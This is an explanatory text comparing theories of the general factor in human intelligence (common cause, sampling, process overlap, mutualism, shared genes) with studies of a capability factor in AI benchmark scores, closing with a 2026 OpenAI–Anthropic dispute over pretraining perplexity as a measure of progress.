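Psychologists have several explanations for the positive manifold. All abilities may depend on one underlying cause, such as how fast the brain works. Different tests may draw on overlapping sets of small mental elements, or on the same few processes for controlling attention. Abilities may also start out unrelated and strengthen one another as they develop, or the same genes may affect many abilities.

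These explanations can all account for the same correlations, and more than one could be true, but they make different predictions. If one cause lies behind every ability, improving that cause would raise them all, but practising a single skill wouldn't improve the others. If abilities help one another grow, improving one should eventually raise the rest.

### A single common cause

Spearman thought that *g* might be a kind of mental energy. Later candidates include processing speed, working memory, brain size and the efficiency of neurons. Researchers can check any candidate, because two tests that have only that cause in common should correlate at λ₁λ₂, where each λ is one test's correlation with the cause.

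Brain size correlates too weakly with intelligence to explain the positive manifold by itself. Tredoux (2025), in *A gaggle of g's*, puts the correlation at about 0.4 among adults. If two tests each correlated at 0.4 with brain size, that alone would produce a correlation of only 0.16 between them, about a third of the usual correlation between tests.

Simple speed is also a poor explanation. *Do Executive Attentional Processes Uniquely or Commonly Explain Psychometric g* (Troche, von Gugelberg and colleagues, 2021) analysed the scores of 228 young adults on 18 tests of reasoning, memory and clerical speed, and on three reaction-time tasks. In one task, people pressed a key when a plus sign appeared in a box. With one box they only had to notice the sign, but with two or four boxes they also had to choose the right key. The researchers separated the part of each person's reaction time that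 was the same in easy and hard versions from the part that grew with difficulty. The constant part, which reflects processes such as seeing the signal and moving a finger, had no clear relationship with *g*. The factor common to the growing parts of the three tasks accounted for about a quarter of the variance in *g*.

A 2005 twin study by Luciano and colleagues concluded that neither perceptual speed nor intelligence causes the other. It is also unclear what speed tests measure. *Genetic and Environmental Associations Between Processing Speed and Executive Functions*, a 2026 study, cites the suggestion that even simple speed tests require people to keep a goal in mind and make decisions.

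The most promising candidate is attention control, the ability to stay focused on a task and ignore distractions. *Attention control and process overlap theory* (Burgoyne, Mashburn and colleagues, 2022) analysed 13 tests taken by 399 people aged 18 to 35. The tests measured attention control, working memory, fluid reasoning and the ability to tell sounds apart. Attention control correlated at 0.98 with the general factor of all 13 tests. With the influence of attention control removed, the correlation between reasoning and telling sounds apart fell from 0.58 to about zero, and the one between reasoning and working memory fell from 0.70 to 0.37.

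This is strong evidence that attention is central to whatever these tests share. But the results don't quite fit a single cause. Working memory and telling sounds apart each correlated so strongly with attention control that they should have correlated with each other at 0.58 or more. They correlated at only 0.38, so removing attention control left a correlation of −0.48, which Burgoyne and colleagues could not explain. The battery also had no tests of vocabulary or general knowledge, which usually have high loadings on *g* but seem to depend less on attention during the test.

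Another difficulty is that attention tasks are themselves cognitive tests. They may correlate with *g* because they need many of the same abilities as the other tests, rather than because attention is the cause. Experiments could settle this by training the proposed cause and testing whether other abilities improve. So far, training working memory has not convincingly improved reasoning, which weakens the case for working memory as the cause.

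### Thomson's sampling theory

Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916, with experiments using dice, that test scores can produce a general factor even when there is no general ability. In the mature version of his theory, the mind contains many independent elements, which he called bonds. A bond might be a gene, a piece of knowledge or a habit of thought. Each test draws on a random selection of bonds, and a person's score is the total strength of those bonds.

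Suppose there are N bonds, all equally variable across people, and that one test uses a fraction *a* of them and another a fraction *b*. By chance, the two tests will share about abN bonds. The variance of each score is proportional to the number of bonds it uses, aN or bN, and the covariance is proportional to the number they share. The correlation is therefore

r = abN / √(aN · bN) = √(ab)

With 1,000 bonds, a test that uses 500 of them and a test that uses 300 will share about 150. The two tests will correlate at 150/√(500 × 300), or 0.39.

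A common cause with loadings of √a and √b on the two tests would produce exactly this pattern, since √(ab) is √a times √b. *Measuring mental capacity* fits a modern version of Thomson's model to test scores and confirms that the model is statistically indistinguishable from Spearman's, although the two describe the brain very differently.

For every pair of tests to correlate at 0.45, the theory requires each test to draw on 45% of all the bonds in the mind, which is a surprisingly large share. Damage to any small part of the brain should then affect nearly every test a little, but brain damage sometimes causes very specific impairments. This is one of three objections that *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, 2006) takes from the psychologists Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck. The second is that some very narrow tests have high loadings on *g*, though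 such tests should use few bonds. The third is that some tests that look unrelated correlate strongly, while repeating digits forwards and repeating them backwards correlate only modestly.

Thomson's defenders could reply that tests do not sample bonds at random, and that related tests use neighbouring parts of the brain. This would explain specific impairments and broad abilities, which purely random selection cannot produce. But it makes the theory harder to test, because Thomson never said what the bonds were. Jensen thought the theory too vague to falsify directly.

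Tredoux objects that the theory assumes what it is supposed to explain. Any bond can contribute to any test, so he regards the bonds as general ability cut into pieces. He is right that the correlations come from the shared bonds and not from chance alone. But the division matters because two people could be equally able through entirely different bonds, and researchers would never find a single property of the brain that corresponds to *g*.

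The theory also predicts that if practice strengthened all the bonds one test uses, a second test that correlated with it at 0.45 would improve by about 45% as much, in standard deviations. Training studies have found no improvement close to this size on the second test, so practice must mostly improve something other than the shared bonds.

### Process overlap theory

Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway proposed a more specific version of sampling in 2016. Conway, Kovacs and colleagues (2021), in *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*, attribute *g* to tests drawing on overlapping sets of processes. Some of these processes are specific to one kind of material, such as words or shapes. Others are executive processes, which people use to keep a goal in mind, select relevant information and suppress the rest. Tests of all kinds draw on executive processes, so scores on them correlate.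 Two verbal tests also share verbal processes, so they correlate more strongly with each other than with tests of other kinds.

Tests can all correlate with one another even if no single process is involved in every test. Suppose three independent processes, A, B and C, vary equally across people. One test uses A and B, another uses B and C, and another uses A and C. Any two tests have one of their two processes in common, so every pair correlates at 0.50. Factor analysis will find one general factor on which each test loads 0.71, although no process is common to all three. Kovacs and Conway simulated data from their theory, which includes no general ability, and report that the data also fit a standard model with a general factor at the top.

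The theory differs from Thomson's in treating executive processes as a bottleneck. In his model, strength in some bonds makes up for weakness in others. In process overlap theory, someone with an excellent vocabulary may still fail a question about a long passage because they lose track of what they are reading. A simple way to represent this is to multiply the chances of success at each stage:

chance of a correct answer = chance that executive processes suffice × chance that specific processes suffice

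Suppose one person's executive processes suffice for 30% of questions and another's for 90%. If the chance that their verbal processes suffice rises from 50% to 90%, the first person's score rises from 15% to 27%, and the second's from 45% to 81%. Verbal skill makes a much bigger difference to the second person's score, so specific strengths and weaknesses should show up more clearly among people with good executive processes. That would explain why correlations weaken at higher levels of ability.

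The strong link between attention control and *g* in Burgoyne and colleagues' data fits this theory and a common cause equally well. To separate the two, Troche and colleagues asked whether different executive processes explain different parts of the manifold. Besides the task with the boxes, their participants did a selective attention test, in which they reported the direction of an arrow surrounded by other arrows, and a sustained attention test, in which they watched a stream of letters for an italic X.

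If the overlapping processes are separate, each should explain something about *g* that the others do not. Selective attention, sustained attention and decision speed all correlated with *g*, but they explained the same part of it. Controlling for them also did not noticeably reduce the links between pairs of abilities, such as memory and reasoning.

This is only moderate evidence against process overlap theory. The study measured just two kinds of attention, and only through reaction times. The researchers also removed whatever all three abilities had in common before looking at each pair, which would have removed any process that all three needed. Troche and colleagues say it would be premature to reject the theory. They suggest a simpler possibility, that harder tasks involve more processes of every kind and that some property of the whole brain, such as the condition of its white matter,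 affects all these processes.

### Mutualism

Van der Maas and colleagues took their model from ecology. When several species in a lake help one another, a change that benefits one will benefit the others, so a lake that is healthy in one way will tend to be healthy in others. Mental abilities might also help one another as they develop. For example, better short-term memory makes it easier to learn good strategies, and good strategies make better use of memory.

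In the model, each ability grows according to

dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ

Here xᵢ is the current level of ability i, and aᵢ is its growth rate. Kᵢ is the limit it would reach alone, which might depend on the part of the brain it uses. Mᵢⱼ is the coupling, or how much ability j helps ability i grow, and the sum covers all the other abilities. The first part describes growth that slows as the ability approaches its own limit. The second part adds the help from other abilities.

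Growth stops when the right-hand side is zero. Dividing by aᵢxᵢ/Kᵢ and rearranging gives

xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼ

so each ability ends up at its own limit plus the help it gets from the others. For all the abilities together, this is x = K + Mx, and solving for x gives

x = (I − M)⁻¹K

where I is the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of the number 1.

With two abilities that help each other equally, with coupling m, the final levels are

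x₁ = (K₁ + mK₂)/(1 − m²)

x₂ = (K₂ + mK₁)/(1 − m²)

Each depends partly on the other's limit. If the two limits vary equally across people and are unrelated, the abilities correlate at

r = 2m/(1 + m²)

A coupling of 0.25 therefore gives a correlation of 0.47, even though the two abilities have nothing in common at the start of the model. Someone whose limits are both 10 reaches 13.3 on each ability. Raising only the first limit to 12 raises the first ability to 15.5 and the second to 13.9.

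Van der Maas and colleagues simulated 1,000 people with 16 abilities each. The limits on these abilities were unrelated, and every pair of abilities had a coupling of 0.05. The correlations between abilities were close to 0.5, and one general factor fitted the data well. When the coupling was stronger within four groups of abilities than between the groups, the simulation produced four broad abilities with a general factor above them.

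They also let the couplings vary at random, so that some pairs of abilities held each other back. Even when about a fifth of the couplings were negative, the correlations stayed mostly positive and their average hardly changed. If mutualism is right, some abilities could directly impede others without destroying the positive manifold.

The model can also explain why test scores in infancy predict adult intelligence poorly. In a 1949 study, Nancy Bayley found essentially no correlation between scores in the first three years of life and scores at 18. In the model, final levels don't depend on where the abilities start or how fast they grow, so early differences fade. Another possible explanation is that infant tests measure different skills.

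One difficulty is that the results depend heavily on the exact strength of the coupling. With 16 abilities and equal couplings, the equilibrium formula gives these correlations:

| Coupling between each pair | Correlation between abilities |
|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.14 |
| 0.04 | 0.26 |
| 0.05 | 0.51 |
| 0.06 | 0.87 |

At a coupling of about 0.067, the abilities help one another so much that they grow indefinitely. The simple model therefore produces realistic human correlations only within a narrow range of couplings, and it does not explain why development should fall within that range. These couplings also make most of each ability depend on the others. In the simulation, the abilities' own limits averaged 3, but at a coupling of 0.05 the abilities reach about 12.

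If abilities started out unrelated, the general factor should also become stronger during childhood. Work by Gilles Gignac suggests that it is fairly stable between the ages of two and a half and ten. This is evidence against the purest version of mutualism, though abilities could correlate from the start for other reasons and still strengthen one another later.

### Do vocabulary and reasoning help each other grow?

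The best-known test of mutualism comes from Kievit, Lindenberger and colleagues (2017), in *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence*. They tested the vocabulary and reasoning of 785 people aged 14 to 25, and tested 566 of them again about a year and a half later. For each ability they estimated an equation of this form:

change in reasoning = β × first reasoning score + γ × first vocabulary score

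A positive γ means that people with a larger vocabulary improved more at reasoning than others who started with the same reasoning score. If *g* alone drives development, neither ability should affect the other directly. In an older theory by Raymond Cattell, people use their reasoning ability to acquire knowledge, so reasoning should help vocabulary but not the reverse. Mutualism predicts effects in both directions.

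Kievit and colleagues found that vocabulary predicted gains in reasoning, with a standardised effect of 0.20, and that reasoning predicted gains in vocabulary, with an effect of 0.14. By one measure of fit, the mutualism model was about 20 million times more likely to be the best of the three, but that figure makes the evidence look stronger than it is. On a different measure, the odds in favour of mutualism over *g* were about two million to one, but they fell to about 35 to one when the researchers let age affect the *g* model more flexibly.

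Sorjonen, Ingre and colleagues (2023) re-analysed the same data in *Dangers of including outcome at baseline as a covariate* and raised a more serious problem, regression to the mean. As in the studies of schooling, the first test measures ability imperfectly. If two people have equal reasoning scores, the one with the larger vocabulary is probably the better reasoner, so that person's reasoning score will tend to rise at the second test even if neither person's ability has changed.

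This could account for the whole result. Suppose nobody's abilities change, reasoning and vocabulary correlate at the usual 0.45, and retest scores correlate at 0.74 for reasoning and 0.87 for vocabulary, which is roughly what the published figures imply. The effect of the first vocabulary score on the change in reasoning is then

r(1 − ρ) / ((1 − r²) · √(2(1 − ρ)))

where r is 0.45 and ρ is the retest correlation for reasoning. This comes to 0.20. The same calculation for gains in vocabulary gives 0.14. These are the effects that Kievit and colleagues reported, so their results are about what we would expect without any mutual help. This doesn't show that vocabulary and reasoning never help each other, but it leaves the study with little power to show that they do.

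A newer study has met similar criticism. Ren and colleagues (2026) tested 160 Chinese primary school children three times and concluded that fluid intelligence and the ability to learn associations reinforce each other. Sorjonen, Melin and Melin (2026), in *Inconclusive mutually reinforcing effects between associative learning and fluid intelligence*, simulated data with the same correlations and analysed them in five ways. The original method again showed that better learners gained more fluid intelligence, though the effect in the other direction was not significant. If learning had this effect, it should have turned negative when the analysis was run backwards in time, but it stayed positive. Another method showed no effects, and a model with no direct links between the two abilities fitted the data very well.

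### Shared genes

Genes could create the manifold if the same ones affect many abilities. The genetic contribution to the correlation between two abilities is

h₁h₂r_g

where h₁² and h₂² are their heritabilities (the share of differences between people that goes with genetic differences) and r_g is the correlation between the genetic influences on each. If both heritabilities are 0.50 and the genetic correlation is 0.60, genes contribute 0.30 to the overall correlation, two thirds of the typical 0.45.

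Twin studies estimate how much genes contribute to the correlation between two tests by correlating one twin's score on one test with the other twin's score on the other test. Identical twins share all their genes and fraternal twins about half, so if both kinds share their environments equally, the genetic contribution is twice the difference between the identical-twin and fraternal-twin correlations. For example, if one twin's vocabulary correlated with the other's reasoning at 0.35 in identical pairs and 0.20 in fraternal pairs, genes would contribute 0.30 to the correlation between vocabulary and reasoning.

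DNA gives a more direct estimate. Researchers measure how strongly many genetic variants are associated with each test, then check whether the variants linked to high scores on one test are also linked to high scores on another. De la Fuente and colleagues did this in 2021 with seven tests from UK Biobank. One genetic factor accounted for an average of 58% of the genetic variance in each test, with a range of 9% to 95%. The tests therefore share many genetic influences, but some also have substantial genetic influences of their own.

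In 2007 Penke, Denissen and Miller suggested an evolutionary reason for this overlap. Everyone carries many slightly harmful mutations, because new ones keep arising and natural selection removes them slowly. Brain development depends on so many genes that a large share of these mutations could affect it. If the average person carried 500 such mutations, the number would vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 22. If each one slightly impaired several abilities, people with fewer mutations would tend to do better at everything. Mutation load would then act like differences in total resources in the car-house paradox, and could hide tradeoffs within each person.

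The DNA results support shared genetic influence in general more than they support this theory, because they come mostly from common variants and harmful mutations tend to be rare.

Even a strong genetic correlation does not show that genes act on a general ability. In the mutualism model, if one set of genes determines the limit on vocabulary and a separate set determines the limit on reasoning, a coupling of 0.25 still produces a genetic correlation of 0.47 between the final abilities. This is because any gene that improves vocabulary also indirectly improves reasoning. Genes could also work through Thomson's bonds or through the speed of the whole brain. The genetic account therefore explains where some of the differences between people come from, but one of the other accounts is still needed to explain how those differences spread across abilities.

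### Telling the accounts apart

Suppose that ten tests all correlate with one another at 0.45. Each account can reproduce this exactly:

| Account | What would produce the correlations |
|---|---|
| Common cause | Each test correlates at 0.67 with the cause |
| Sampling | Each test draws on a random 45% of the bonds |
| Process overlap | Any two tests share processes that account for 45% of the variance in each |
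| Mutualism | Each ability helps every other one, with a coupling of 0.072 |
| Shared genes | Each test has a heritability of 0.50, the genetic correlations are 0.90, and nothing else links the tests |

Because these correlations are all equal, they contain only one piece of information. Real correlations differ, which helps a little in telling the theories apart. Van der Maas and colleagues point out that some versions of mutualism do not match any factor model, such as one in which the helpful links form a circle. But each theory can be adjusted to fit most patterns of correlations, so the useful evidence has to come from how abilities change.

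If a common cause develops as a child grows, it should raise the child's abilities together. Demetriou, Spanoudis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Structure and Change*, examined this in four studies of children aged 4 to 17. Differences in *g* between children were only very weakly related to how individual children developed. In one study, which tested children three times at yearly intervals, the children who improved broadly in the first year were not the ones who did so in the second. This fits badly with a single cause that grows faster in some children than in others, and with a version of mutualism in which the couplings never change. However, measures of change are often unreliable, which would weaken any relationship, and Demetriou and colleagues used a model to fill in some of the time points in two of the studies.

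Decline in old age is much more coordinated: about 60% of the variation in how people change is shared across abilities. This is easy to explain if ageing damages the whole brain. Kievit and colleagues suggest that mutualism could explain it too, since a failing ability would stop supporting the others. To decide between these explanations, researchers would need to test people often enough to see whether a loss in one ability comes before losses in others.

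Identical twins provide another test because they have the same genes, so differences between them come from experience, chance or measurement error. If abilities strengthen each other, as mutualism proposes, a twin who acquires a larger vocabulary should also come to reason better than the other twin. With a coupling of 0.25 and unrelated outside influences on the two abilities' limits, the differences within pairs should correlate at 0.47, or somewhat less with imperfect tests. If the manifold were purely genetic, these differences should not correlate at all. A correlation near zero in a large study would be strong evidence against mutualism, but a positive correlation would be harder to interpret because an illness or a better school could affect several of one twin's abilities directly.

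Experiments would be more decisive, but existing ones test some theories better than others. Working memory training lasts for weeks, which is too short to test mutualism, since mutualism describes effects that build up over years of childhood. Schooling lasts long enough, and the Edinburgh study found that its benefits looked more like separate effects on particular skills than a rise in *g*. But children learn many subjects at once in school, so we can't tell whether learning one helped with the rest. A better experiment would randomly assign young children to several years of extra teaching in vocabulary alone, and then test their reasoning.

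## Do scores on AI benchmarks rise together, and where do they come apart?

AI models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, and the pattern is stronger than it is for people taking intelligence tests. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, such as several hundred science questions or a list of software bugs to fix. Developers and independent testers run many models on the same benchmarks, so researchers can analyse the scores as if the models were people and the benchmarks were tests. The general factor they find this way is the capability factor.

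Models differ from people in ways that affect the correlations. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, points out that models learn from overlapping collections of internet text, that developers try to raise scores on benchmarks they know about, and that each model is meant to improve on earlier ones. In a sample of models released over several years, scores may therefore rise together partly because newer models are better overall, much as they would in a class that mixes toddlers with teenagers.

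### From 2024 to 2026

Ilić and Gignac did the first large study, using scores from March 2024. They cut their sample from 3,862 models to 591 because many were near-copies of one another. The 12 tests covered commonsense reasoning, mathematics, reading and knowledge of subjects such as law and medicine. All the correlations between tests were positive, ranging from 0.35 to 0.99 with an average of 0.73, and the capability factor accounted for 66% of the variance.

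The models' average correlation of 0.73 is far above the human average of about 0.45, but their tests were more reliable and covered a narrower range of abilities, which could explain the whole gap. The models' tests had a median reliability of 0.97, partly because many had hundreds of questions. Ilić and Gignac put the reliability of human subtests at about 0.75 to 0.80 in practice. Correcting for unreliability raises the human average to about 0.58 and the models' average only to 0.75. The models' tests also used only words or numbers, and none measured spatial ability. People's scores on verbal subtests correlate at 0.55 to 0.60, or roughly 0.7 to 0.8 after the same correction, which is similar to the models' average.

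Newer studies cover a wider range of tasks and have found correlations at least as strong. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) used a July 2026 leaderboard from the independent tester Artificial Analysis. Ninety-six entries had scores on all 12 benchmarks, although some entries were the same model run with more or less reasoning. Four benchmarks imitated paid work, such as professional assignments and tasks in a computer's command line. Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, with an average of 0.79, and the first principal component accounted for 79% of the variance. In a set of twelve human tests that all correlated at 0.45, it would account for about 50%.

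*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variance among 156 models on 10 benchmarks. Its scores also came from Artificial Analysis, so this is not independent confirmation. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, keeps its own collection of scores and sorted its benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other. The median correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different ones. A model's score on a mathematics benchmark therefore predicts its coding scores nearly as well as it predicts its scores on other mathematics benchmarks.

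Correlations this high make it much easier to rank models than people. If ten benchmarks all correlate at 0.79 and scores follow a bell curve, one of two randomly chosen models will beat the other on all ten about 45% of the time, compared with 18% for two people taking ten tests that correlate at 0.5. In the other 55% of pairs, each model wins on at least one benchmark, so which one ranks higher can still depend on how the benchmarks are weighted.

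### Are newer models simply better at everything?

If we tested children aged five to fifteen together, vocabulary would correlate strongly with running speed, because older children are better at both. Release dates can similarly make benchmark scores correlate, because newer models tend to score higher. In Krakauer's data, release date predicted 47% of the variance in scores on school arithmetic and 72% on graduate-level science questions. This would make the two sets of scores correlate at √(0.47 × 0.72), or 0.58, even if they were unrelated among models released on the same day.

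Adjusting for release date removes the part of each score that the date predicts. The remaining correlations show whether models that are unusually good at one thing for their time are also unusually good at others. Krakauer tried this with 19 models and five benchmarks covering general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, coding and graduate-level science. The first principal component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%, and all ten correlations between benchmarks stayed positive, averaging 0.71.

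Zhu measured the capability factor differently, by extracting three factors and calculating how much of their combined variance belonged to the largest. Adjusting for release date reduced this share from 74.5% to 59.6%, a drop of 14.9 percentage points. The estimate is very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from a 32.7-point drop to a 5.3-point rise. When Zhu counted each model once instead of counting its different settings separately, the drop was 24.1 points. In the main analysis, the usual test for the number of factors still supported only one after the adjustment.

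Model size is another possible explanation for why scores rise together. Models with more parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, tend to do better at most tasks. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, studied 4,395 models whose parameter counts were public, using 19 sets of questions from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark. The questions ranged from spotting sarcasm to working out what shape a piece of code would draw. The average correlation between scores on different sets was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after Kearns removed the part of the scores that size predicted.

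| | Adjusted for | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krakauer, 19 models | Release date | First component's share of all variance | 90% | 77% |
| Zhu, 96 entries | Release date | Largest factor's share of the variance three factors account for | 74.5% | 59.6% |
| Kearns, 4,395 models | Number of parameters | Average correlation | 0.64 | 0.48 |

The capability factor therefore partly reflects progress and scale, but a substantial positive manifold remains after adjusting for them. Kearns's adjusted average of 0.48 is close to the human figure. The exceptions were some pairs of question sets that became weakly negatively correlated after the adjustment, so among models of equal size, those better at one task were sometimes slightly worse at another.

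Kearns argues that the largest factor, which accounted for 72% of the shared variance, was mostly a stand-in for model size. When the analysis included size, the largest factor accounted for only 41%. But that analysis also rescaled the scores, so that a given improvement counted for more near the top or bottom of the range. Rescaling alone produced almost the same result, again with a largest factor of 41%. Rescaling therefore seems to have caused most of the drop, and including size added little.

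Adjusting for release date or size can also remove real causes of abilities rising together. Newer models have better training methods and data, and one such improvement may raise scores on every benchmark. Zhu therefore treats the part of the scores that tracks release date as containing real progress. The unadjusted correlations are more relevant to whether abilities have improved together over time, and the adjusted ones to whether a buyer choosing among current models can expect the best coder to also be the best at mathematics.

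### Has the capability factor weakened since 2024?

Krakauer divided the models into four periods and analysed four benchmarks in each. He argues that the capability factor was strongest in 2023 and early 2024, when developers were all building larger models in much the same way, and has weakened as developers have specialised.

| Period | Models | Average correlation | First component's share |
|---|---|---|---|
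| February 2019 – February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 – March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April – September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

The last row is the most dramatic, but it covers only four models. With so few, even four unrelated benchmarks would typically give a first component of around 60%, so a share of 64% is almost uninformative. Krakauer also reports that the second component grew to 1.88, on a scale where each benchmark contributes 1 and the total is 4. This can't be right, because the first component's 64% is 2.56, which leaves only 1.44 for all the others. The figure seems to be too high by a factor of 4/3, which would make the correct value about 1.41. Krakauer accepts that four models are too few to confirm a second factor, and no second factor passed his significance test in any of the samples large enough to test.

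He gives more weight to a fall from 92% to 77% between the second and third periods, which he found when he also included the graduate-level science benchmark. The average correlations behind these shares are about 0.90 and 0.71, and with only seven models in each period, chance could easily produce a difference that large.

Krakauer says the fall in correlations cannot come from the passage of time, because models within a period are only months apart. But scores on competition mathematics were rising by about 34 percentage points a year, and the second period lasted thirteen months while the third lasted six, so progress would have inflated the correlations more in the second. Some benchmarks were also becoming too easy, which reduces the differences between the best models' scores, just as easy questions can hide differences between very able people.

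He considers his most important result to be a change in what the capability factor measures. When he added DeepSeek V3 to the sample, the first component rotated by 6.4 degrees, much more than it did for most other models. However, this rotation barely changes the weights on the five benchmarks, and one unusual model caused it.

Zhu's data are more recent and include far more models. The two sets of results are not directly comparable because the benchmarks differ, but a first component that explained 79% of the variance in July 2026 is hard to reconcile with a capability factor that had been weakening since 2024.

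### Do abilities trade off beneath the capability factor?

Krakauer also correlated the scores after removing the first component. Seven of the ten correlations were negative, and their average was −0.24. He concluded that once general capability is accounted for, improvements in one area trade off against another, such as knowledge against coding.

The average doesn't support this. Removing what five benchmarks have in common pushes the remaining correlations down to an average of about −1/(5 − 1), or −0.25, even if no abilities compete. Krakauer's average of −0.24 is almost exactly what the subtraction alone would produce.

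The differences among the ten correlations are more informative. Competition mathematics and graduate-level science correlated at +0.59 after the subtraction, and school arithmetic and coding at +0.53, while school arithmetic and graduate-level science correlated at −0.80. This suggests two clusters, one of difficult reasoning and one of routine step-by-step work, which would be the models' equivalent of broad abilities. The negative correlation does not show that the clusters compete, because school arithmetic and graduate-level science correlated at +0.47 when Krakauer removed only the effect of release date. That was the weakest of the ten correlations in that analysis, but models that were good at one for their time still tended to be good at the other.

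### What a single score leaves out

Epoch AI combines 39 benchmarks into one score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which lets researchers compare models that have not been tested on all the same benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150 on this index, and GPT-5.4 Pro, released the following March, scores about 158.6. The index has a median correlation of 0.90 with the individual benchmarks, partly because it is calculated from them.

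Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looks for patterns in benchmark scores beyond general capability. The first principal component accounted for about half the variance, less than in Zhu's data, and all its weights were positive. The second component was borderline statistically significant. It gave positive weights to benchmarks in which a model operates a computer or carries out long tasks, and negative weights to some vision and very difficult math benchmarks. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

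Like tilt in people, this describes what a model is relatively good at. A second component must be uncorrelated with the first, so it must have some negative weights when all of the first component's weights are positive. The negative weights therefore do not mean that skill at using a computer makes a model worse at mathematics. Epoch AI thinks the pattern reflects Anthropic's focus on coding and long tasks. The analysis also used estimates for many missing scores, based on the scores of similar models, which makes a borderline component less certain.

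Zhu tested how much a single score misses by predicting models' results on one benchmark from their results on others. He did this for each of the four benchmarks that imitated paid work, using the remaining eleven as predictors. A model's average on those eleven explained 77% of the variance. Three factors, which allow for different profiles of strengths, explained 81%. This small improvement was statistically reliable with the two prediction methods that worked best. With two others, which were based on decision trees and made larger errors, the three factors predicted worse than the average did.

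A separate ability for paid work does not explain the improvement. The four work benchmarks did not form their own factor under the rule Zhu had chosen in advance, and profiles also improved predictions for most of the other benchmarks. Zhu notes that the number of factors researchers find depends on their rule for counting them. Maimon and colleagues found eight factors when they analyzed 60 models on 44 benchmarks.

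Scores might correlate less on tests unlike the usual benchmarks. Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models three tests adapted from psychology: puzzles made of abstract figures, a search for hidden tokens, and a card-sorting game whose rule changes without warning. Models' average scores on the three tests correlated at 0.86 with their average on ordinary benchmarks. But scores on the image version of the figure puzzles correlated at only 0.09 with the benchmark average. This might be a real exception to the manifold, like face recognition in people, but with at most ten models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7.

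### Putting people on the same scale

The capability factor describes how models differ from one another, not how they differ from people. Haznitrama and colleagues found that models did better on the psychological tests when the material was in text than in images. People showed no such advantage on the search task, and they did better with images on the figure puzzles, solving about 81% of the image version and 43% of a text version. On the search task, adding a written description to the images raised GPT-5's score from 0.63 to 0.99, although the description contained no new information.

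The versions of the tests that were hard for people also differed from those that were hard for most models. Two people's patterns of scores were usually similar, with a median correlation of 0.79. Of the ten models, only GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro matched people's patterns about as closely as people matched one another's. For the other eight, the correlation with the human pattern was close to zero or negative. All ten models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be more like people in this respect.

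If people beat a model on image puzzles but lose to it on text puzzles, no single scale can describe both results, because placing either the people or the model higher would contradict one result. Describing people and models together therefore takes at least two dimensions, even if one is enough for models alone.

Suppose that scores on image puzzles and scientific knowledge correlate at 0.60 both among models and among people. People are two standard deviations ahead on the puzzles, and models are two standard deviations ahead on scientific knowledge. In a combined sample with equal numbers of models and people, the correlation is −0.20. The same effect occurs when combining two generations if average scores on the two abilities moved in opposite directions between them. Models can therefore have a strong capability factor without passing people on every ability at about the same time,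 and Chilson and Schwitzgebel's "strange intelligence" is compatible with a nearly perfect manifold among models.

### The dispute over perplexity

In November and December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed in public about whether one number could be the main measure of progress. Developers first train a model to predict text, a stage called pretraining. The model gives a probability to each possible next word or piece of a word. Its loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the one that came next. Lower loss means better prediction. If *p* is always 0.5, the loss is 0.69, and if *p* is always 0.6, the loss is 0.51.

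Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that most techniques in modern AI harness intelligence that comes from one much simpler process, learning to predict or compress a very large body of data. This is close to a common-cause theory of the capability factor, but unlike with most such theories about people, researchers can directly measure the cause it proposes. Pachocki has also proposed that developers use perplexity to compare their models and to inform shared safety standards.

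OpenAI measured how well its models predict its own code. Overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and that a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that log-perplexity has been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. Over several years, then, lower log-perplexity, which means better prediction, has gone together with much greater ability.

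Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on December 4. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but objects to relying on it for a limit. Pretraining loss leaves out the next stage, reinforcement learning, in which developers train a model by rewarding successful attempts at tasks such as solving science problems and writing code. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the reply, gives these examples from OpenAI, with an index of overall capability in the last column:

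| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 was the best of the four at predicting text, but o1 and o3, which had much more reinforcement learning, were more capable. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. These examples suit Kaplan's argument, so they do not show how often capability differs from what loss would predict.

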